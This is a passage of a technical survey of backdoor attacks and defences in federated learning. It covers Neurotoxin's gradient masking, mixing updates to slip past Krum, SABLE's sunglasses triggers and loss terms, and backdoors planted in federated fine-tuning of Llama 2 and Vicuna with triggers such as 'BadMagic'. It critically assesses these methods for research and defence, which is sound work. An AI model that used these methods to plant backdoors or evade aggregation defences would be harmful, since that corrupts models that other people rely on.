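Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past all these filters, as well as robust aggregation, by keeping the backdoor's deviation δ small. This deviation is the distance between the average update that honest clients would send and the average that malicious clients would send. Outlier filters and robust aggregation work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out or exceed a limit.

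Methods that repair the finished model have the opposite weakness. The server can fine-tune the model on a small set of clean data, which removes a weakly inserted backdoor. Removing a strongly inserted one takes so much retraining that the model's ordinary accuracy suffers. If a filter catches everything with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3, an attacker can still succeed by staying between the two limits, at 4 for example. Fenaux and colleagues recommend combining a filter with a repair method, and conjecture that some combinations leave no gap.

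The argument is a plausible rule of thumb, but it doesn't fit every filter. FoolsGold gives a lone attacker full weight no matter how far its update is from the rest. A filter strict enough to stop small deviations will also reject honest clients with unusual data.

To test the idea, Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. Against clipping, this attacker scales its update to exactly the permitted length. Against Krum, it mixes its intended update with the honest average:

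submitted update = a × malicious update + (1 − a) × honest average

The attack simulates Krum with different values of a and uses the largest one at which Krum still selects the malicious update. Against FLAME, it adds two training penalties, one if the update points away from the accepted cluster and one if the update is too short.

The researchers used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Their repair method fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client has. In the table, "multi-metrics" is a filter that combines three distance measures and keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages.

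| Server's rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker, whose backdoor kept an 87% success rate. Fine-tuning combined with Krum, multi-metrics or FLAME withstood all eight. The three combinations also worked on uneven data (α = 0.5) and on handwritten digits.

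Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but they count an attack as successful only if it works more than half the time. With multi-metrics, the trigger worked on over a third of images, which could be enough for an attacker who can try several times. The combinations also reduced accuracy. With eight attackers, the model reached 84.6% accuracy without a defence, almost ten points more than with FLAME and fine-tuning.

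They designed adaptive attacks against 13 defences and ran seven of them. They did not run the attack on AlignIns, reasoning that it works on the same principles as the attacks on Krum and multi-metrics. It would train the largest entries of the update on clean data, so that their signs match the majority, and hide the backdoor in the remaining entries.

The main experiments also leave out natural triggers, for which δ alone may not predict whether fine-tuning works. In Neves's experiments, honest training almost removed a backdoor on dogs but not one on Southwest planes, which were missing from honest clients' data. A server's 2,000 clean images would probably lack them too. The fine-tuning in *Hammer and Anvil* uses much larger training steps than an honest client would, so it might still move the weights far enough to erase such a backdoor, though this would reduce accuracy further.

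## 2022 to 2026: natural triggers with updates trained to look benign

*Attack of the Tails* made backdoors last by choosing inputs that are absent from honest clients' data. Later attackers also chose which weights to change, and trained their updates to stay close to honest ones. In 2026, researchers combined these techniques with natural triggers such as sunglasses. When such an attack gets past a defence, the reason could be either the trigger or how the update was trained, and researchers can determine which only with a controlled comparison.

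### Weights that honest clients leave alone

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors fade with the example of one that depends on a single weight. The attacker raises the weight and then leaves. Honest updates will eventually move it back unless honest clients rarely change that weight. A small share of the weights usually accounts for most of the magnitude of the honest clients' combined update, so an attacker can avoid those weights and still have most of the network available for the backdoor.

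The malicious client identifies the k% of weights that changed most in the global model's previous round, and sets their gradients to zero at every step of its own training. For example, suppose a model's five weights last changed by (0.9, 0.05, −0.4, 0.01, 0.02) and k is 40. A gradient of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) then becomes (0, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1).

The best values of k were much smaller, mostly 5% or less, so the attacker could still change at least 95% of the weights. Avoiding many more weights made the backdoor fade sooner. One set of word-prediction backdoors lasted 124 rounds with no weights avoided, 302 rounds at k = 1% and only 16 rounds at k = 45%. Presumably, the weights left at k = 45% were too few or too unimportant to learn the backdoors well.

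### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it keeps working more than half the time after the attack ends. The server picked ten clients per round, one of them malicious during the attack, and clipped their updates with the tightest bound that did not harm honest training. The table compares Neurotoxin with the same attack without the restriction on weights.

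| Task | Inputs under attack | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, Reddit | "People in" a named place | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Next word, Reddit | People of a named skin colour | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Next word, Reddit | "Roads in" a named place | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| Next word, Reddit | "Roads in" a named place | 100 | 159 | 173 |
| CIFAR-10 images | One common class | 250 | 116 | 279 |
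| CIFAR-100 images | One common class | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Neurotoxin's advantage was largest after short attacks. When the attacker had 100 rounds to insert the backdoor about roads, the ordinary attack's backdoor lasted almost as long as Neurotoxin's.

The most important result for semantic backdoors came when Zhang and colleagues shortened a three-word trigger to one common word that honest clients often type. The ordinary attack's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's stayed at about 122. An attacker therefore doesn't need a rare trigger to make a backdoor last, at least for a while.

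Results on rare inputs were mixed. Neurotoxin roughly doubled the lifespan of the Southwest Airlines backdoor on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the Southwest backdoor faded too slowly for the researchers to measure its lifespan. They couldn't measure one for the Swedish sevens either, but there Neurotoxin did much better than the ordinary attack and stayed above 50% success for thousands of rounds. When they added letters to the digit task, the gain was marginal. They suggest that honest clients then had less data related to the backdoor, so they erased less of it and Neurotoxin had less effect. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the large gain on digits alone.

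Neurotoxin also added little durability on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights, because the ordinary backdoor already lasted well. This agrees with *Attack of the Tails*, which found that larger models are easier to backdoor.

*BackFed* criticises the experiments for training and testing the backdoor on the same data. A model could score well by memorising those examples, so the reported lifespans may overstate how long the backdoor would work on new photographs of the same kind. The comparison between the two attacks is less affected, since both had this advantage.

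A backdoor's long lifespan doesn't make its update hard to detect. Neurotoxin doesn't change the weights that honest updates change most, which could make its update stand out to a defence such as AlignIns that compares the largest entries. FLAME largely stopped Neurotoxin in the earlier tests. Weak noise also hurt Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack, cutting its lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Noise disturbs every weight equally, including the ones Neurotoxin uses, which honest training normally leaves alone.

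Zhang and colleagues tested one detector, which tries to reconstruct each update and flags those it reconstructs badly. The detector failed to stop the attack on handwritten digits. They attribute the failure to the attacker's use of realistic images instead of artificial patterns, but they give no result for a pixel trigger to support this explanation.

### Pixel patterns fitted to the model

An attacker with a pixel trigger can adjust both the pattern and the model to suit each other. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) flip the signs of about 1% of the weights in each layer, choosing those that matter least to the main task, so that the model responds strongly to the trigger. They also adjust the trigger's pixels to strengthen that response.

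Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, train a second network to generate faint noise for each image. They limit the change to any one pixel, which spreads the noise across the whole picture, partly to evade trigger searches such as Neural Cleanse. The attacker also keeps its update within a fixed distance of the global model and alters only weights that honest clients seldom change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, choose a pattern that changes the model's output as much as possible when stamped on an image. They also penalise distance from the global model. Attackers who use pixel triggers can therefore keep their updates small and confine them to rarely used weights too.

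Defences vary widely in how well they stop such attacks. *Defending the Edge* reports that an optimised trigger called A3FL worked 92.5% of the time without a defence, 91.9% with DeepSight and 1.3% with FeRA. Some of A3FL's reported strength may come from a programming error. *BackFed* found that the published code gave images with the trigger pixel values that no real image could have, and that correcting this made the attack much weaker.

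### Sunglasses and a small blue cap

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) applies similar training to natural triggers, in an attack called SABLE. In one task, a model classifies hair as black, blond, brown or grey in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the attacker wants it to answer "black" for anyone wearing sunglasses. In the other, a model recognises German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, and the attacker wants it to mistake a stop sign with a small blue cap above it for a sign about priority, such as a yield sign.

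The attacker makes the training images with MGIE, an image editor that follows written instructions. The attacker gives MGIE a photograph and asks it to add black sunglasses, sometimes marking the area around the eyes. MGIE fits the sunglasses to the shape and lighting of the face and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The researchers discarded results with obvious distortions.

Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each client had 1,000 faces or 500 traffic signs, unevenly distributed by class. Each malicious client also had 300 edited faces or 100 edited stop signs, along with the originals.

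Herath and colleagues also used MGIE to make the test images, which leaves some doubt about what the model learned. If it learned to recognise sunglasses, the backdoor is semantic and real sunglasses should trigger it too. But image editors can leave faint traces in a picture, and if the model learned those instead, the backdoor is closer to a pixel-trigger one. Testing the model on unedited photographs of people in sunglasses would help settle this, but the researchers leave tests with physical objects to future work.

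### How SABLE trains the update

The malicious client minimises

loss = L_class + λ_sep · L_sep + λ_reg · L_reg

L_class is the classification error, with true labels for clean images and the attacker's label for edited ones. The second term uses pairs consisting of an original image x and its edited version x′:

L_sep = max(0, δ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²)

Here φ is the activations just before the class scores, and δ is a margin. If δ is 10 and the squared distance between the two sets of activations is 4, the penalty is 6, and it falls to zero once the squared distance reaches 10. The two pictures show the same face against the same background, so the model can separate them only by responding to the edit.

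L_reg is the average squared difference between the client's weights and the global model's. It discourages large updates, much as constrain-and-scale did in 2018. Herath and colleagues also describe a step, borrowed from Neurotoxin, that weakens changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

The paper compares SABLE with an attack it labels "Bagdasaryan-style", which trains on clean and edited images without the two extra terms. This attack also doesn't scale up its update, so it is essentially data poisoning with the same sunglasses and blue cap. The table gives attack success rates.

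| Server's rule | Faces, ResNet-18: plain | Faces, ResNet-18: SABLE | Faces, VGG-16: plain | Faces, VGG-16: SABLE | Signs, VGG-16: plain | Signs, VGG-16: SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 84.7% | 83.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 94.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 80.2% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
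| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 57.6% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

SABLE made a large difference under Multi-Krum in all three experiments, and under FilterFL in the two that used faces. Its effect was smaller under plain averaging and the trimmed mean, where the change in attack success rate ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 6.5. Under FLAME, it gained half a point with ResNet-18 and ten points with VGG-16, another image network. The second gain is uncertain because the plain attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 points. On traffic signs, FLAME failed to stop even the plain attack.

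SABLE's success against Multi-Krum sometimes lowered accuracy on clean inputs. With ResNet-18, accuracy on clean faces was 79.5% under SABLE, compared with 89.9% under the plain attack and 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. A server operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the eight-point drop from the honest-client baseline. With VGG-16, SABLE lowered accuracy by less than one point on faces and about four on signs.

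On faces, SABLE also did slightly better under Multi-Krum than under plain averaging. Multi-Krum may have accepted the malicious updates and rejected honest ones, as Krum did in earlier experiments. If it kept five updates out of eight, including both malicious ones, the attackers' share of the average would rise from 25% to 40%. The paper doesn't report how many malicious updates each defence rejected, so this explanation can't be checked.

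### Is it the sunglasses or the training?

Both attacks use the same natural trigger, so SABLE's gain under Multi-Krum must come from how it trains the update. Multi-Krum limited the plain attack, which lacks that training, to 52% on faces and 63% on signs. Herath and colleagues acknowledge that "semantics-driven triggers alone are not sufficient" to get past defences reliably.

The SABLE paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the defences that the attack evaded as "effective against simpler patch triggers", and warns that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat. The paper did not test a corner patch. SABLE's loss would also work for a pixel trigger, because an attacker who stamps an image still has the unstamped original. To find out whether sunglasses are harder to detect than a stamp, a study would have to train both triggers with and without that loss. SABLE's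 experiments did this only for sunglasses.

The paper also doesn't report how often an unattacked model gives the attacker's answer, because its results for honest clients alone list only ordinary accuracy. A clean hair classifier may label hair black too often when the person wears black sunglasses, just as the clean model in *XMAM* classified 29% of green cars as birds. Because there are only four possible answers, ordinary error could account for part of the 59% success rate under FLAME.

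Two malicious clients out of eight would also be a large share in a system with many participants. In a separate test with ten clients, SABLE's success rate rose as Herath and colleagues increased the number of malicious clients from one to four. With four, it reached 100% under plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

A server might detect SABLE from how long clients take to train, without inspecting their updates. On the same hardware, malicious clients took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long to train as honest ones. The researchers point out that an attacker can hide the delay by using a faster machine.

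### The colour of the trigger

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) then tested how much the object's colour matters in *Color Matters*. They used the hair classifier with ten clients, two of them malicious, and added black or white sunglasses or face masks to photographs of people. The attacker tried to make the classifier label black hair as blond in one set of tests and blond hair as black in the other. Each comparison used the same source photographs, so only the colour of the added object was meant to differ.

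| Object | Target hair colour | Plain attack, black object | Plain attack, white object | SABLE under Multi-Krum, black object | SABLE under Multi-Krum, white object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask | Black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

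The mask colour closer to the target hair colour had the higher success rate in all eight comparisons. The researchers report a gain of about 3 to 7 points, but the differences in their table range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest difference is the least certain, because the black mask's success rate under Multi-Krum varied greatly between runs.

A similar pattern appeared in the 2018 word-prediction experiments, where a backdoor needed a shorter update if the target word was already a plausible continuation. A white mask may likewise bring a face closer to what the model has learned about blond people, so the attacker has less to change. But a clean model might also make this mistake more often with a white mask than with a black one. *Color Matters* doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't give success rates for a clean model either.

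The original SABLE experiment paired black sunglasses with black hair, the more favourable combination. But with black hair as the target, the colour of the sunglasses changed the success rate by less than four points. Colour also can't explain SABLE's advantage over the plain attack, because both used black sunglasses.

Other details of the set-up mattered more. With black sunglasses as the trigger and black hair as the target, the plain attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 77.2% of the time in the first paper and 96.6% in the second. The second study used ten clients instead of eight and attacked only images of people with blond hair. Differences this large make it risky to compare a semantic backdoor from one paper with a pixel trigger from another.

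In *Color Matters*, the feature-separation term in SABLE's loss has a weight (λ_sep) of 5, while the closeness term has a weight (λ_reg) of only one millionth. Even an update of length 10 would add at most 0.0001 to the loss. The closeness term can hardly have influenced training in this study, so feature separation and the step borrowed from Neurotoxin are likelier reasons for SABLE's success under Multi-Krum. The first paper varied λ_sep and λ_reg and found that moderate values of each worked best under the trimmed mean, but it did not test the Neurotoxin step separately.

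### Phrases and nonsense words in language models

Federated learning of language models now often means fine-tuning, in which clients adapt a large pretrained model. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, so clients send the server updates only to the added ones. For a model with seven billion weights, an update can still contain almost 17 million numbers.

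Experiments on text can come fairly close to the comparison missing from the SABLE experiments. The trigger can be a meaningless string, which is similar to a pixel pattern, or ordinary words that a user might type anyway. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) compared the word "Firstly" with strings such as "cf" and "tq". They used Vicuna and Llama 2, each with seven billion weights, and two sets of general-knowledge questions. A tenth of the training data contained the backdoor.

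| Model and questions | Attack success, "Firstly" | Attack success, meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Vicuna, SimpleQuestions | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2, SimpleQuestions | 95.2% | 92.8% |

The results for the two kinds of trigger were within three points of each other every time. "Firstly" is a common word, but few quiz questions contain it, so honest clients' examples probably did little to counteract the backdoor.

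In this study, no client was malicious; the attacker planted poisoned examples in public data that honest clients then used. Krum and FreqFed (which examines the frequency components of updates) kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients had such data. Once most clients had it, every defence tested became much less effective. *ProtegoFed* (2026) also reports that existing defences fail when poisoned examples are spread among all clients, and proposes that clients filter their own data instead.

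Zhao and colleagues also tracked how strongly the backdoor showed in the combined update, and found that the signal rose quickly and then faded. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on the poisoned examples, so they no longer change the update much. A server that starts checking for backdoors late in training may therefore find nothing unusual, whichever kind of trigger the attacker used.

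*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest figures on detection. In its experiments, ten clients, four of them malicious, fine-tuned three language models over 20 rounds. One attack used the nonsense word "BadMagic" as its trigger, and another used the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". The table shows results for Llama 2 with a backdoor that makes its answers negative in tone.

| Defence | Malicious updates flagged, nonsense word | Honest updates flagged, nonsense word | Malicious updates flagged, phrase | Honest updates flagged, phrase |
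|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7.5% | 60.8% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| FreqFed | 37.5% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 60.8% |
| FedGraph | 95.0% | 1.7% | 100% | 0% |

FLAME caught the ordinary phrase more often than the nonsense word, whereas FreqFed did the opposite. Both flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. FLAME's figures imply that it rejected about four of the ten updates per round, leaving six, the smallest possible majority. The four attackers' updates were apparently so similar that FLAME usually kept them in that majority and rejected honest clients instead.

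FedGraph uses this similarity to detect attackers. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by how many links it has, how close it is to the other clients in the network, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. If the four attackers are all linked to one another and the six honest clients have no links, the honest clients have identical descriptions and form the majority, so the server discards the other four. On the negative-answer task, the nonsense word worked 71% of the time and the phrase 81% under plain averaging, but neither worked at all under FedGraph.

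Like FoolsGold, FedGraph would probably miss a lone attacker. When data was more uneven (α = 0.1), it detected 98% of malicious updates for the nonsense word and 81% for the phrase. When data was less uneven (α = 0.5), it detected slightly more for the phrase than for the word.

Some of the other results in the paper are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues also tried to make the models answer harmful requests, but the backdoor had very little effect on Llama 2, which answered 48% of them with the nonsense word as the trigger and 44% without it. They tested ordinary usefulness by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, and reported a figure above 250,000 for plain averaging. That is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models, so either the fine-tuned model had stopped working or something was wrong with the measurement. FedGraph's figure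 was 353, which is still very poor.

Backdoors based on meaning may also be easier to remove from language models than those based on rare strings. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack in which the server plants advertisements in the answers of a question-answering model. When clients fine-tuned the finished model on their own clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. The researchers attribute this to the trigger's ordinary meaning, which continued training can affect, and contrast it with earlier backdoors that used rare words.

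## Tests under realistic participation and without a central server

SABLE's attackers controlled two of eight clients and took part in every round. Other attack papers make similarly generous assumptions, which would be hard to meet in a network of millions of phones. The attacker would have to infect a large share of the phones, and the server would have to pick enough of them for the same round. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that their attack weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients.

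*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) developed this objection and argued that breaking into devices is expensive, so a realistic attacker would control only a tiny share of clients. It concentrated on untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on every input. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks did less damage when the share of malicious clients was low, though plain averaging still lost some accuracy on three datasets when that share was only 0.01%.

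Khan and colleagues then ran an untargeted attack on a much larger population, 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 50 users in each round. The attack did serious damage when 20% of users, more than 60,000 people, were malicious. Below 2% it had no effect, even though the server simply averaged the updates.

These thresholds don't apply to backdoors. An untargeted attack has to counteract honest clients' updates across the whole task, while a backdoor changes the model's output for only a few inputs, which honest clients may not have in their data. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, 0.01% of clients were enough for an average success rate of 50%, but only because the server did not limit the norm of updates.

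### Waiting to be selected

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, apply the same objection to backdoors. Some attacks need several malicious clients in every round. The original tests of the split trigger, for example, had four attackers in each round of ten, and the later reassessment traced most of the split trigger's advantage to the extra contributions. Chen and colleagues calculate that to have a 99% chance of getting at least four clients into a round of ten, an attacker must already control 71 of 100 clients, which is most of the network. (The exact figure is 69, because the server doesn't pick the same client twice in a round.)

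Their second calculation is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, or 0.1 to the fifth power, but that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls ten of 100 clients has at least one of them participating in 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

An attacker may not need to take part in consecutive rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, a single malicious client takes part in one round in ten on average. Wang and colleagues gave their edge-case attacker this schedule in 2020, and the backdoor still worked. Random selection is therefore a serious obstacle to attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round, but a much smaller one to a backdoor that fades slowly between the attacker's rounds.

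### Backdoors under practical conditions

Chen and colleagues dropped several of the usual assumptions at once in their experiments. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random, and between 1% and 10% of all clients were malicious. The attackers could not see honest updates or scale up their own. Clients had uneven data, some trained for less time because their devices were slow, and some lost their connection before sending an update. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds so a brief peak would not count as success.

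Under idealised conditions, several attacks had success rates close to 100% on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. The difference was clearest on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, where the edge-case attack remained effective at every share of malicious clients, while the split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the split trigger worked well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on two collections of text.

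Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests "substantially overestimate" the risk. They plot the success rates but don't state how many percentage points each attack lost, so the size of the overestimate is hard to judge. Model replacement's poor result is unsurprising, because their threat model rules out the scaling it depends on.

The result on Texas100 fits the evidence that backdoors on rare inputs last longer, because such a backdoor would weaken less between the rounds in which the attacker participates. But the paper doesn't give the target labels or explain what an edge case is in this dataset, where each record has 6,170 yes-or-no features. A clean model may often misclassify a rare combination of diagnoses anyway.

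None of these experiments included a defence, so they can't show which backdoors are harder to detect. Leaving out defences does match common practice. Chen and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they examined offered no explicit protection against poisoned updates. The other three offered Krum, Bulyan or both.

### Defences that passed easy tests

Defence papers have the opposite problem. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 of them and found that about 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, and about half used IID data. Only 24% tested a large population from which the server selects a few clients per round, and 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients. According to the abstract, around 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but the main text gives 30% as the share that used MNIST, so "only" may be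 too strong.

The choice of MNIST as a test dataset matters because attacks on it tend to fail even against weak defences, as Khan and colleagues showed when they re-tested three defences with 20% of clients malicious. Their attacks were untargeted, so the results concern lost accuracy rather than backdoors.

With the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. The method of dividing the data among clients also affected the results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attacked model had 59% accuracy with a Dirichlet split and 75% with another common method, each at its most uneven setting. The Dirichlet split resembles real populations more closely because it gives clients different amounts of data and different sets of classes. A stronger attack lowered accuracy under this split to 51%.

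FLDetector, the second defence, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far from the prediction. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after the researchers slightly altered the images or labels. It caught none on FEMNIST, which contains characters from real writers, because the honest updates varied enough to make the malicious ones hard to distinguish. FLDetector also needs each client's past updates, which a server rarely has if it picks a few phones out of millions.

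The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack by estimating what the honest clients would have sent. It restored MNIST accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the original. The repaired models remained 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison with equal communication, retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached 76%.

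These failures probably apply at least partly to backdoors. FLDetector missed attackers because honest updates varied so much, and a backdoor attacker can hide in the same variation. A backdoor update may also need to deviate less from honest ones, since it doesn't have to lower overall accuracy.

### Edge cases in a benchmark of 17 defences

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. *BackFed* had already shown how much implementation details matter, for example when correcting a programming error made the optimised trigger A3FL much weaker. A second benchmark, FLPoison (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines 15 attacks with 17 defences and reports edge-case results separately.

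All clients took part in every round, and the attackers controlled either 24 of 50 clients or 4 of 20, which are favourable conditions for an attacker. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the defences. "One step" means that clients send an update after a single training step, and "several passes" means that they train for longer before sending one.

| Images | Client data | Local training | Pixel trigger (BadNets) | Edge case |
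|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IID | One step | 50.1% | 70.7% |
| MNIST | Uneven | One step | 89.8% | 31.9% |
| MNIST | IID | Several passes | 63.0% | 57.5% |
| MNIST | Uneven | Several passes | 90.2% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | One step | 71.5% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | One step | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | Several passes | 72.7% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | Several passes | 78.8% | 34.7% |

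The BadNets pixel trigger did better in seven of the eight settings, and on CIFAR-10 it led by at least 25 points in every setting. The edge-case attack also reduced ordinary accuracy more. On MNIST, average accuracy was 84.5% under the edge-case attack and 94.2% under BadNets, so a server that monitors accuracy would have been more likely to detect the edge-case attack.

This is strong evidence against the idea that edge-case backdoors get past defences more easily in general. It is weaker evidence about edge-case attacks tuned to one kind of defence, as Wang and colleagues' was. The average over 17 defences also includes several that hardly affect either attack, and it doesn't show how many malicious updates the server identified.

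When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%, the success rates of BadNets and the split trigger rose clearly, but that of the edge-case attack changed little. A few attackers may be enough when few honest clients have data that contradicts the backdoor. FLPoison did not include a semantic backdoor on common inputs.

### Small triggers and large ones

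Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested how the strength of a trigger affects defences. Their intrusion-detection models classify records of network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Two of the ten clients were malicious and added a fixed amount to the first few features of a record, then labelled it harmless.

The defences in this study, including FLTrust, rely on a small set of clean data that the server holds. Tusar and Sazid propose RepGuard, which scores each client by comparing how the clients' models represent and classify this data, and discards the clients with the lowest scores.

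With a trigger of size 0.5, the attack succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At size 2 and above, it succeeded almost every time with or without a defence. The researchers had standardised the features, so these sizes are probably in standard deviations.

This pattern fits the earlier theory that a stronger trigger needs a smaller change to the model's weights. A smaller change is harder to detect with a defence that looks for unusual models. The study tests neither semantic nor edge-case backdoors. Real traffic also has to follow network protocols, so an attacker may not be able to shift some features by two standard deviations.

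Defences did make a strong trigger less effective on one of the three datasets, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, where 96% of the traffic is harmless. A trigger of size 5 worked 99.9% of the time without a defence and 40% to 59% of the time with FLTrust or a version of RepGuard.

Results also varied a lot between runs. Tusar and Sazid repeated each test with six random seeds, and an apparent advantage for RepGuard on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 after three seeds became statistically insignificant after six. Across the paper's tables, the attack success rate under RepGuard with a trigger of size 1 ranges from 40% to 68% in what appear to be very similar settings. A ten-point difference in a paper with one run per setting may therefore be due to chance.

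### Training without a server

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models directly with a few others, called their neighbours. There is no server and no single global model. After training on its own data, client i computes

new wᵢ = a · wᵢ + (1 − a) · AGG(its neighbours' models)

AGG can be a plain average or a robust rule such as Multi-Krum, and a is the weight the client gives its own model. If a is 0.5 and a client has ten neighbours, plain averaging gives one malicious neighbour a weight of 0.05. In a ring, where each client has two neighbours, the same attacker gets a weight of 0.25.

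Each client now has to detect attackers from a much smaller sample. Suppose three of 20 clients are malicious and each client has ten neighbours chosen at random. Attackers make up 15% of all clients, but about one honest client in eight would have all three as neighbours, which is 30% of its neighbourhood. A rule designed for at most two attackers in ten would fail there, and the client would then pass on a contaminated model.

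Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested the Neurotoxin attack with and without a central server on the task of recognising physical activity from phone sensor data, with 15% of clients malicious. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a filter called SPP held the attack's success rate to between 16% and 21%. Some of that may be the rate expected without a backdoor, since the dataset has only six activities. Without a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME became less reliable, and the attack succeeded almost every time under SPP. Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that the local models gradually absorb the backdoor, after which a malicious model looks normal beside them.

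They then tested 13 defences against stronger pixel-trigger attacks. IBA, which adds faint noise fitted to each image, reached at least 67% success on CIFAR-10 against every defence, even with IID data. On traffic signs, five defences kept its success rate below 10% with IID data, but only three of the 13 kept it below 50% with uneven data.

The backdoor's success also depended on the shape of the network. Without a defence, the activity backdoor peaked at 97.8% in a ring and at 65.3% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each, as the weights above would suggest. However, some defences that failed in networks with more shortcuts between distant clients removed the backdoor from the ring within 16 to 24 rounds. A sparse network lets an attacker dominate its neighbours, but it also slows the backdoor's spread.

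The backdoors in *BackDFL* all use an added trigger. A semantic or edge-case backdoor might behave differently, because honest clients' corrections also have to spread through the network. An honest client with pictures of Southwest planes would first correct its own model and then its neighbours' models, while clients on the other side of the network might benefit much later. None of these studies tested this.

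### Asking the neighbours

A network without a server offers one new source of evidence, because several honest clients receive the same attacker's model. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in ARGUS, a defence described in *Your Neighbors Know*. Each client searches every model it receives for a small patch that makes the model assign images to one label, much as Neural Cleanse does. If it finds one, it checks the results of the sender's other neighbours and rejects the model only if enough of them recovered a patch with a similar shape.

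The comparison is necessary because uneven data cause many false alarms. A client with mostly cat pictures may send a model that is easily pushed towards "cat", and each of its neighbours will find some pattern that pushes it that way. But these patterns look random and differ from neighbour to neighbour, whereas clients that examine a model with a real backdoor triggered by a corner stamp tend to recover marks in the same corner.

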